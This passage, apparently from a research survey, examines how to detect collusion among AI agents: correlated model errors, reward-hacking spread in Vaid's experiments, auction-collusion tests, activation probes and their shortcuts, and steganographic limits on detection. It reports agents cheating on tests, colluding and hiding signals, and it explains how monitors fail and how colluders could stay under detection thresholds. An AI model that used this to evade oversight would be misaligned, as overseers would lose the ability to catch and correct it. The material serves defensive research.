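Suppose two models answer four-option questions with 80 and 70 per cent accuracy. If they were independent and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.3)/3, or 58 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

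Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. *N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4.

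Some of this correlation comes from the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But two forecasters that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would depend only on what happened. Hard questions inflate agreement just as popular pages inflate overlap. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues with a null model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

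A page's degree in the BiCM plays the same role as a question's difficulty here, and neither accounts for preferences shared by copies of one model. On Hugging Face, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that accuracy did not explain. The clusters seemed to follow shared developers and model families.

### Shared schedules

Agents can also act in step because they wake at the same time. Most agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, ran on software that wakes them at intervals of four hours or more to read and post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) analysed two weeks of activity by 55,932 Moltbook agents.

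Suppose two agents wake exactly every four hours, starting at random times. They have a 1 in 12 chance of waking within ten minutes of each other, and if they do so once, they will do so at all 84 wake-ups in two weeks. Under a test that treats the wake-ups as independent, the expected number of matches is only seven. Among 1,000 such agents, about 41,600 pairs would match every time by chance. Shifting one agent's whole sequence around the clock, as described earlier, gives the correct p-value of about 1/12.

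Li measured how regularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, only 15.3 per cent had a ratio below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign that the agent was running by itself. More than half had a ratio above 1, which Li attributes to people prompting their agents.

Those labels are uncertain. In the first version, dated five days earlier and covering 22,020 agents, Li put 26.5 per cent of accounts in the regular group and found that the accounts' content and ownership agreed with the timing labels. That agreement disappeared with more data and a changed method. The remaining support for the labels comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Li reports that accounts run by people returned first, but also that scheduled agents resumed before their operators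 did, and these two claims conflict.

Sometimes the common cause is itself the misconduct. Four Moltbook accounts wrote about a third of all comments in the early data, and when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person's script ran all four. If so, the accounts had no need to communicate, but a platform that bans comment farms would still want to find them.

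### Imitation between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how a forbidden behaviour spreads when agents can see each other's work. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only a program that cheated could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled by whether the system had accepted it.

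In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, compared with 7 per cent of agents working alone. The agents had seen nothing from each other, so this difference was not evidence of an arrangement. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, and four of 68 team agents cheated without it.

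Imitation came later. In live teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates too. When Vaid controlled what the agents saw by planting the record, cheating by the same model rose from 44 per cent with no accepted cheat to 96 per cent with one, a smaller but still large effect.

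Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents that cheated in the first experiment all wrote their own code, so a detector looking for identical text would have missed them. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, so a defender who saw only the outcome would find the cheating agents tightly clustered.

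Copying a forbidden cheat counts as collusion under a broad definition, since the agents gain an advantage that their instructions rule out. But nobody arranged it, and the remedy differs from the one for arranged collusion. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating sharply, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat.

### Putting the model and task into the null model

The obvious remedy is to include in the null model which agents share a model or a task. Suppose 1,000 agents each edit about 50 of a wiki's 10,000 pages. They run on ten models, with 100 agents per model. Half of each agent's edits go to a set of 250 pages specific to its model, and half go to other pages. Two agents on the same model then share about 2.6 pages on average, but the BiCM expects only 0.43. With a Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent, the BiCM flags pairs that share at least eight pages, which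 includes about 230 innocent pairs.

A better null model would fix the average number of agents *of each model* that edited each page. This is the same as fitting a separate BiCM to each model's agents. If its probabilities are right, nearly all the false alarms disappear, but two copies of one model must share 16 pages before the test flags them, so a colluding pair could share twice as many pages as before without being caught.

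The model-by-model version of the BiCM can lose all power to detect larger coalitions. Suppose 20 agents are the only copies of their model on a wiki where all pages are otherwise equally popular, and all 20 agree to meet on ten pages. Under the ordinary BiCM, the probability that two agents share ten pages by chance is less than one in a trillion. Under the model-by-model version, the fitted probability for those pages is 1, because the coalition's behaviour is fitted as a preference of the model. The shared pages then no longer count as evidence, just as when every agent on a wiki joins a coalition. If another 80 copies had ignored those pages, the fitted probability would be 0.2, and two copies would be expected to share an average of only 0.4 of the ten pages.

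Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they fitted their null model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models fell to the level of noise, because the null model attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlations returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a null model with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement. They advise deciding from theory what the null model should be allowed to explain away, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

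A useful rule for agent logs is to condition on variables the operator fixed before the agents could interact, such as the model, assigned task, permissions and start time. A coalition can change which pages a model's copies edit, so the defender should estimate this from other copies of that model.

### Shuffles, controls and experiments

A defender can make the same adjustment without fitting a statistical model by shuffling labels only within strata, groups of agents that share a model or task. Suppose 30 agents use a wiki, six of them on the same task. One operator runs three of those six and no others, and its three agents are the only ones to edit a certain page. If the defender shuffles the operators' names among all 30 agents, the chance that this operator's name lands on exactly those three is 1 in 4,060. If the defender shuffles only among the six agents on the task, the chance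 is 1 in 20. If the operator ran all six, shuffling within the task would change nothing and the test would have no power. Vaid's main comparisons similarly count cheats separately for each programming problem before pooling the counts.

Matched controls keep the coalition out of the baseline. The defender runs copies of the same model on the same task without any shared channel and measures how much their behavior overlaps.

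However, some collusion depends on a common cause. In the quiz game of *More than Independent*, copies could pass on forbidden answers only if they guessed the same title for a wiki page. They often did, because they tended to think of the same titles. With Qwen3-8B, 51 per cent of the titles were the question's own wording. Averaged over five models, copies that lacked an answer got it from another copy's page in 17 per cent of cases with two copies and 56 per cent with 128. Isolated copies would choose many of the same titles, so the matching titles would look innocent against a matched baseline.

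The game's answers were random numbers, so an agent that hadn't been given an answer but got it right after reading another copy's page had almost certainly used what it read. A defender can set up a similar test by giving each agent a private random number. If one agent's number turns up in another agent's work, a shared model or task can't explain it.

Another option is to cut a channel for randomly chosen groups of agents and see whether their behaviour changes. This stops coordination that depends on the channel but leaves common causes in place. Suppose a defender blocks messages in 10 of 20 groups. If all 10 blocked groups then show less overlap than all the others, the p-value is 1 in 184,756. Because the groups were chosen at random, this requires no assumption about how pages or agents differ. Moltbook's shutdown hit every agent at once and forced operators to log in again, so its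 effects are much harder to interpret.

Cutting a channel may not stop collusion, because the agents may have another channel, as those on the German wiki did, or may not need one. Blocking messages also stops permitted cooperation and imitation, so a change in behaviour shows that the channel mattered but not that anyone used it to break a rule.

### Bids that costs should explain

Economists have worked on this problem for decades, because competing firms also face common causes. When the price of asphalt rises, every road builder bids more. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived two tests for auctions in which the lowest bid wins the contract. In simplified form, they start from a regression such as

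bid of *i* = constant + β(*i*) × *i*'s distance + Σ η(*i*, *j*) × *j*'s distance + residual,

where distance is how far a firm is from the job and the sum runs over its rivals.

Conditional independence requires that two firms' residuals be uncorrelated once the regression has accounted for public information about costs. Cartel members often fail this test because they plan their losing bids together. Exchangeability requires that bids depend on firms' costs rather than their identities, so β must be the same for every firm, and a firm must react the same way to any rival ten miles away. Cartel members may fail this test because they compete less with each other than with outsiders.

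Bajari and Ye applied the tests to 495 road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Two pairs of firms failed at least one test: firms 2 and 4, and firms 2 and 5. The introduction says the owners of firms 2, 4 and 5 had been punished for bid rigging, but the paper later names the owners of firms 1, 2 and 5, so only the second pair clearly matches the punishments. Bajari and Ye then asked two industry experts what profit margins were plausible. Collusion would have implied much higher margins than the experts gave, and the final analysis put the probability of competition close to 1.

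The tests assume that each firm's private costs are independent of the others' and that the analyst can observe the public part of costs. They also need firms to have bid in enough of the same auctions. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) tests independence for pairs of firms that share at least five auctions, but with only five, a correlation must exceed about 0.96 to be significant at the 1 per cent level. A cartel that includes every firm in the market can pass both tests if each member calculates its competitive bid and adds 10 per cent.

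The independence assumption may not hold exactly for AI bidders. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 20 models bid in simulated auctions without exchanging messages, using three different prompts for each model. After the researchers removed the variation that public information could explain, bids from two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for agents on different models. The same-model effect is small, since a single pair would need about 2,400 auctions to have a 50 per cent chance of failing a test at the 1 per cent level, but it would be detectable in a large market.

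Dependence among real bidders can be far larger. Xu and colleagues also studied 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. A test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 to keep false alarms to 5 per cent among the bidder pairs they treated as honest. Collecting more data would not lower that threshold.

Exchangeability looks more promising for AI agents. Two copies of one model may interpret the market in the same way, but they have no reason to compete less aggressively against each other unless they have recognised each other or learned to cooperate. The defender would have to keep the requirement that an agent treats all rivals alike, but drop the requirement that β is the same for every agent, since different models may respond to costs differently.

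### Bids that no competitive firm would make

*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a firm's bids make sense for a firm that wants to win, rather than whether two firms' bids are alike. In about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national auctions in Japan, unusually few losing bids were just above the winning bid, so winners could have bid slightly more and still won.

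Suppose a firm wins 200 auctions, and raising all its bids by 1 per cent would have lost it only one of them. It would have earned more by raising them, whatever its costs. The original bids make sense only if the increase would have lost the firm at least 1 per cent of its wins, or about two auctions, even if the work costs nothing. With realistic costs, it would have to lose more, because it gives up less profit on each lost contract.

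Lower bids also looked attractive, because cutting bids by 2 per cent would have multiplied the number of wins in the city auctions by about 4.5. By the same reasoning, passing up that gain makes sense only if costs exceed about 97 per cent of the bid. The gap above the winning bid disappeared for three of four groups of firms once Japan's competition authority began investigating them. The fourth initially denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time.

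This approach tolerates common causes such as related costs and shared information, which the analyst need not observe. But it assumes that firms maximise their profit in each auction and that winning one contract doesn't change the cost of the next. Chassang and colleagues say that failing the test does not necessarily mean collusion. With AI agents, the most likely innocent explanation is bad bidding. If a model tends to bid less profitably than it could, all its copies will fail the test.

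### Auditing a pricing algorithm for regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator audit each seller's own data. The test measures the seller's calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more another price would have earned on those same occasions. A seller passes if its regret shrinks towards zero. Sellers may use private information about demand, so two sellers that raise prices together because demand has risen can both pass.

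Suppose a seller's costs are 4 per unit and, given its rivals' prices, it sells 10 − *p* units at price *p*. At a price of 8 it earns 4 × 2 = 8, but at 7 it would have earned 3 × 3 = 9. If it keeps charging 8, its regret stays at 1 or more and it fails the test. A seller holding its price up as part of a cartel typically fails in the same way, because it would earn more by undercutting the others.

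The auditor has to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The 2024 version therefore required algorithms to try every price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop that requirement and use the highest regret compatible with the data. They also show that comparing the seller's record with the best single price for the whole period is too weak a test. A rival can manipulate an algorithm that passes only that test into charging more than the competitive price.

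The audit depends on sellers reporting their costs honestly. If the seller in the example claimed costs of 6, a price of 8 would appear to earn 4 and a price of 7 only 3, so the seller would pass. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Does collusion need communication?

Tacit collusion means keeping prices high without an explicit agreement, for example because every seller expects a price war if it undercuts the others. Xu and colleagues point out that the legal test for collusion is a meeting of minds, which pricing agents may never have had. The economic tests do not require one. A seller that passes up a profitable price cut for fear of retaliation can fail both Chassang's and Hartline's tests, even if it has never exchanged a message.

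Among AI agents, this is collusion as defined at the start if the agents respond to each other and nobody in charge allowed the result. Two copies of a model that bid alike without responding to each other have only a common cause, though their similar bids may still lose the seller money in an auction. Punishing their operators would make little sense, but a platform could limit how many bidders use the same model.

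Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion. In the Ethereum auctions, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. The sum of squared market shares, a standard measure of market concentration, was about 3.5 times as high when the identities were grouped by operator.

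## How detectors perform on AI agents in experiments

Researchers can simulate teams of AI agents and choose which agents get an instruction or an opportunity to collude, so that they know who colluded. Unlike the network tests described so far, the detectors in these experiments use the agents' messages, their rewards or the inner workings of their models. But the experiments show how a detector can score well without detecting collusion, and a test on logs can go wrong in the same ways.

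### Collusive talk and collusive gains

Agents with a private channel may not use it to collude, or may try to collude but gain nothing. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this with teams whose best possible score they could calculate. In one task, each agent in a software team picks a job. The team earns points for finished jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when a job suits its agent badly or two agents pick the same job. The value lost is the gap between the team's score and the best possible score.

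The researchers also calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If each colluder could have earned one more point and each of the other agents three more, the advantage is two points.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They compared these runs with runs that had only a public channel, using the same ten random seeds. The same seed produces the same tasks and costs, so differences in problem difficulty cancel out. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

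Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average rating by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition's advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. Models with a larger rise in the rating did not have a significantly larger rise in the advantage, so a test on messages and a test on rewards could flag different teams.

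Even the evidence about messages is weaker than it looks. The half-point change is small, and one version of the scale defines 2 as mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of an unprompted message, an agent claims a task and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is what the team was supposed to do. The private channel also gave the two agents more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues say they cannot fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the rank correlations between their ratings and the model's were only moderate (0.37 to 0.67, depending on the question).

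For one model, GPT-4.1-mini, the private channel did raise the coalition's advantage, by 2.18 (one-sided p = 0.02), when the researchers increased its runs to 50 seeds. But they chose this model because it had already shown a large gain, and a Bonferroni correction for 19 models at the 5 per cent level would require a p-value below 0.003. They describe the result as exploratory.

Colluders can also fail for reasons unrelated to their intentions. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments, which had fewer useful actions available, often did not. A test that measures only gains will miss these attempts. The measure also requires the defender to know who is in the coalition and what every choice was worth, which makes it more useful for auditing a simulation than for searching a live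 platform.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

An operator that runs the agents itself can also look at their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether probes can detect collusion.

In each training scenario, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the colluding runs, two members receive a secret motive for preferring the worse option and agree on a plan in private. All four members then discuss the choice for three rounds and vote. The probe finds the direction in which colluders' activations differ from those of honest members, and scores each agent by how far its activations lie in that direction.

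The benchmark compares five ways of turning four agents' data into one number for the group:

- the highest score;
- the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest;
- a classifier that uses four features of the scores: their variance, range and mean, and the difference between the top two and bottom two;
- a classifier that uses the agents' full activations, arranged in order of their scores;
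- the average similarity between the agents' activations, which doesn't use the scores.

For every model, at least three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees. Rose and colleagues then applied the same probes to six other kinds of work, such as slipping a security flaw through code review or slanting a research report. They also tested them on a blackjack game in which one colluder counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual table talk, using a code the two invented beforehand. Each cell below gives the AUROC on the new kinds of work, then on blackjack.

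| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Top two minus bottom two | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Four features | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted activations | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
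| Similarity of activations | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

No method is best everywhere. Activation similarity works best on gpt-oss-20b but is no better than chance on new kinds of work with Qwen3-32B. A defender has to choose a method before knowing which will work, so the best figure in each column overstates what the defender can expect.

The AUROC figures also overstate how well the detector would work in use. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the collusion on the new kinds of work at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is itself uncertain, because the benchmark has only 36 honest runs of this type. One per cent of 36 is less than one run, so the threshold has to allow no false alarms, and a detector with none in 36 runs could still have a true false-positive rate of up to 8 per cent.

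### Scoring before the vote

The way researchers select and score their cases can reveal which ones involve collusion. Mohsin and Rahman reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B. They instructed anywhere from one member to all but one to collude. Their main comparison has 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent discussions, although the abstract gives the number of committee episodes as 2,500. They counted an attempt as successful if every colluder voted for the target option, which happened in 412 attempts.

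By this definition, every successful case contains votes for the target, but few innocent cases do. A rule that flags any group in which somebody voted for the target therefore has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote, though it detects nothing before the vote. Two language models that read the discussions had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues describe the timing inconsistently, taking the activations from the discussion rounds in one appendix and from the final recommendation in another. They kept only the 36 of 50 colluding runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the hesitant and failed attempts that would also occur when a detector is in use.

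### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In NARCBench's committees, all the colluders and none of the honest agents were instructed to collude. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding innocent groups that resemble colluding ones. In 300 of their 1,900 innocent discussions, some agents received the full instruction to collude plus a note that they had decided against it, and then refused in the private channel. In another 600, agents used a private channel for honest purposes. In 300 more, an agent openly stated a preference for the target or the chair openly favoured it on cost grounds. The remaining 700 were ordinary discussions.

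The results before the vote, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones, were:

| Detector | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained as in NARCBench | 6% | 0.78 |
| Word-count classifier on the agents' messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Better of two language-model judges | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with the innocent look-alikes | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 0.91 |

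The probe trained as in NARCBench has a higher AUROC than either text-based detector but catches far fewer attempts at this false-alarm rate. Its scores did not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46), so it had apparently learned to detect agents with a secret instruction.

With refusers and other look-alikes in its training data, the probe catches 86 per cent of attempts and separates colluders from refusers perfectly. But it could have learned to detect the note about their decision, which the refusers' prompts also contained. Mohsin and Rahman therefore deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages. The AUROC for individual agents fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with code review or other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

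Some of the drop may be because the probe's training data included no contexts with these parts missing. But other results also suggest that the probe mainly detects the instruction. It flagged 59 per cent of the groups in which agents received the instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. A version that runs during the discussion usually raised its alarm in the round when the instruction arrived. The scan statistic described earlier also identified the colluders perfectly from this probe's scores, but on this benchmark that mostly means identifying which agents received the instruction.

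Detecting an instruction to collude is still useful if an outsider has inserted it into an agent's input and the operator can't see it. But finding the instruction doesn't justify accusing the agent of collusion, since the agent may have refused to follow it.

To test whether activations also reflect an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction but told them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. Both groups had the instruction, so a probe trained to separate the clearest joiners from the refusers could not rely on it. After the researchers removed the instruction, the probe still separated colluders from refusers in the main experiment, with an AUROC of 0.73.

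Used as a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, this probe caught only 19 per cent of collusion attempts. Adding honest groups to its training data raised that to 45 per cent, but adding more colluding agents did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed on something honest, so it partly detects agreement in general. If one group in 1,000 were colluding, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be correct, even with the 45 per cent detection rate.

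The researchers also trained the goal into the model, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on the replies of colluders and another on the replies of honest coordinators. The probe trained with look-alikes separated agents running on the two copies almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), so it does not respond only to instructions in a prompt. But at its original threshold it flagged 21 per cent of the runs with the honest copy. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of those runs, but it caught only 14 per cent of the colluding ones. The probes may have reacted to the style of the replies used for fine-tuning instead of the goal.

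### How much the messages and actions reveal

Defenders who can't see inside the agents have to rely on what the agents say and do. In 57 per cent of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. These attempts usually failed, and they make up only 19 per cent of the successful attempts but about five in six of the failed ones. A text monitor would therefore catch a larger share of the successful attempts, which matter most, than its overall recall suggests.

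To estimate how much any reader could learn from the agents' public positions, the researchers had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on all the labels. It caught 5 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman treat this as an upper limit for monitors that read the discussion. But the word-count classifier caught 20 per cent, so the wording must carry information that the positions do not, and a monitor that reads the text better might catch more than 20 per cent.

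In the blackjack game, accuracy depended on what the reader was told about the scheme. Without guidance, Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 colluding games and none of the 20 honest ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40. When Rose and colleagues told Sonnet about card counting, it flagged 19 colluding games and nine honest ones. Given examples of card counting that used other codes, it classified all 40 games correctly. Given only examples from the committees, which the probes had also been trained on, it flagged 11 colluding games and no honest ones.

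Blackjack also allows a direct test of the agents' actions, because the partner's bets should rise and fall with the card count. The correlation between bets and count averaged 0.42 for the partners and was close to zero for everyone else, but in individual games it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95. Each game has only eight hands, so the correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be significant at the 1 per cent level, and only two of the 20 games reach that. An average of 0.42 over 20 games would be more than four standard deviations above zero, so a casino that could follow the same pair through all 20 would have strong evidence that the partner was using the count. It would still have to rule out that the partner was counting cards independently.

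### Collusion without an instruction

Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on collusion that nobody had requested. They used a setting from another research group in which two agents check each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving work it couldn't verify. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

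The agents mentioned collusion in their explanations of their verdicts in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the agents colluded on purpose or just judged badly. If they just judged badly, a detector that found no collusion would have been right.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes the other group had released. It also did no better than chance (0.50), but a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly in their channel. This does not necessarily contradict the count of two in 229, because Rose and colleagues generated new episodes and looked only at the agents' explanations and reflections, not at everything the agents said to each other.

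A second test imitated agents sharing solutions on a message board. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. An AUROC based on four positive cases provides very little information. Most experiments use instructed collusion partly because positive cases are hard to produce without it.

### Controls for a test on logs

Mohsin and Rahman turned their findings into a list of controls for testing any collusion monitor. The last column of the table below gives the equivalent controls for a test on logs.

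| Control | Shortcut it exposes | Equivalent for a log |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the outcome and include failed attempts | Using the result that defines the label | If copied answers identify the colluders, leave those answers out of the test |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | Detecting the instruction | Include agents with the same model and task that work alone |
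| Include honest private coordination | Detecting any cooperation | Include permitted teams, such as a writer and a fact-checker |
| Try a detector that uses only simple features | Detecting unusual activity | Use only each agent's number of edits and active hours |
| Test on new wordings and tasks | Memorising the training cases | Test on a later month and a different task |
| Report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, with enough innocent cases | Hiding useless alarms behind a high AUROC | Report recall at 1 and 0.1 per cent |

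The simple-features control matters most for logs, which consist largely of such features. A classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54. A test on a wiki log could similarly appear to detect collusion just because the colluders in the experiment edited more often than the innocent agents. The BiCM accounts for differences in the number of pages edited, but not in working hours or edit length.

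To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, researchers need at least 299 independent innocent cases with no false alarms. For 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. Mohsin and Rahman's extended set has 3,894 innocent discussions, so a rate of 0.1 per cent allows about four false alarms. At that rate, the probe trained with look-alikes caught 70 per cent of attempts, and the probe trained on free choices caught 24 per cent.

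### From small committees to large populations

Most of the probe experiments used open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest models of 2026. Larger or differently trained models might have different internal representations of a plan to collude, or might collude more skilfully. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, one person wrote all the instruction wordings and code-review scenarios, and both tasks consist of a discussion followed by a decision.

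Adding even a few agents can make collusion harder to detect. When Rose and colleagues doubled the committees from four agents to eight, the best AUROC for Qwen3-32B on the new kinds of work fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded. In blackjack, every method still scored close to 1.00.

Part of the difficulty is that the highest score among innocent agents tends to rise with the number of agents, purely by chance. If honest scores follow a bell curve and a defender flags a group by its highest score, keeping false alarms at 1 per cent requires a threshold about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean for four agents and about 4.3 for a thousand.

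These experiments also can't show how well a network test would work. Four agents form only six pairs, and a committee discusses a single question, whereas a wiki has thousands of pages across which an unusual overlap could stand out.

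## Agents that adapt to the test

Most of the agents in these experiments did nothing to avoid detection. But agents that know about a test, or notice which of their partners get flagged, may change their behaviour until they pass. How much this protects them depends on how closely collusive traces can resemble innocent ones.

Ghanem treats collusion detection as steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in innocent-looking material. Ghanem assumes the colluders try to pass each other as much information per round as they can while keeping the relative entropy between innocent and collusive traces below a limit. They may know how the detector works, but not which innocent cases the defender used to set its threshold. Ghanem proposes letting the two sides adapt to each other repeatedly and reporting how detection changes, because a detector that does well against one fixed scheme may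 fail against agents that can switch to another. Ghanem labels the result tables as placeholders, so the paper offers a theory and an experimental plan but no results yet.

### The most that any test can detect

A test divides all possible traces into those it flags and those it doesn't. Innocent agents produce a flagged trace with probability α, the false-positive rate. Colluders produce one with a probability equal to the test's power. The gap between these two numbers cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the innocent and collusive distributions give to any set of traces. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(ε/2), where ε is the relative entropy between innocent and collusive traces in nats. Therefore

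power ≤ α + √(ε/2).

This holds for every test that uses the same traces. Flagging agents at random gives a power of α, and if ε is 0.005 nats, no test can exceed that power by more than √0.0025, or five percentage points.

Suppose two agents each choose between two equally common options in every round. Innocent agents match half the time, and colluders match 55 per cent of the time, which makes ε about 0.005 nats. With data from only one round, the defender's best test at a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags a random 2 per cent of matching pairs. Its power is 1.1 per cent, far below the 6 per cent that the bound allows.

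### Evidence adds up

Over *n* independent rounds, the relative entropies add up to *n*ε, so the bound becomes α + √(*n*ε/2). In the example, the possible gain over chance rises from 5 percentage points after one round to 50 after 100. After 400 rounds, the bound no longer rules anything out.

Counting matches works as a test in this case, although a weak bound doesn't prove that a good test exists. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the count detects the colluding pair half the time after about 540 rounds and 90 per cent of the time after about 1,300. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) describes the general result that if the hidden message takes up a fixed share of the material, the probability of missing it falls exponentially as the amount of material grows.

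Gaps in the log slow the test down. If the defender sees a random half of each agent's actions, both agents' choices are visible in only a quarter of the rounds, so the test takes about four times as long.

### The square-root law

The colluders can still stay hidden if they depart less from innocent behaviour in each round as the log grows. If they add *m* extra matches over *n* rounds, the total relative entropy is about 2*m*²/*n*, which stays constant only if *m* grows in proportion to √*n*.

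| Rounds in the log | Extra matches at which the count catches the pair half the time | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 116 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,163 | 0.12% |

In steganography, the practice of hiding messages, this is called the square-root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested three ways of hiding messages in digital images against four detectors, and the results followed the law closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for material in which each element depends on the one before. An agent's log is more like this material than like a series of independent rounds.

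The law conflicts with one of Ghanem's conclusions. Ghanem argues that for any false-positive rate there is a fixed covert rate, in bits per round, below which detection is infeasible. This holds for a log of a given length. But a message sent at a constant rate grows in proportion to *n*, which is faster than √*n*, so a long enough log exposes it. The safe rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Ghanem's example of 0.005 nats is for one decision, and after a thousand such decisions, counting matches would catch the pair about 80 per cent of the time.

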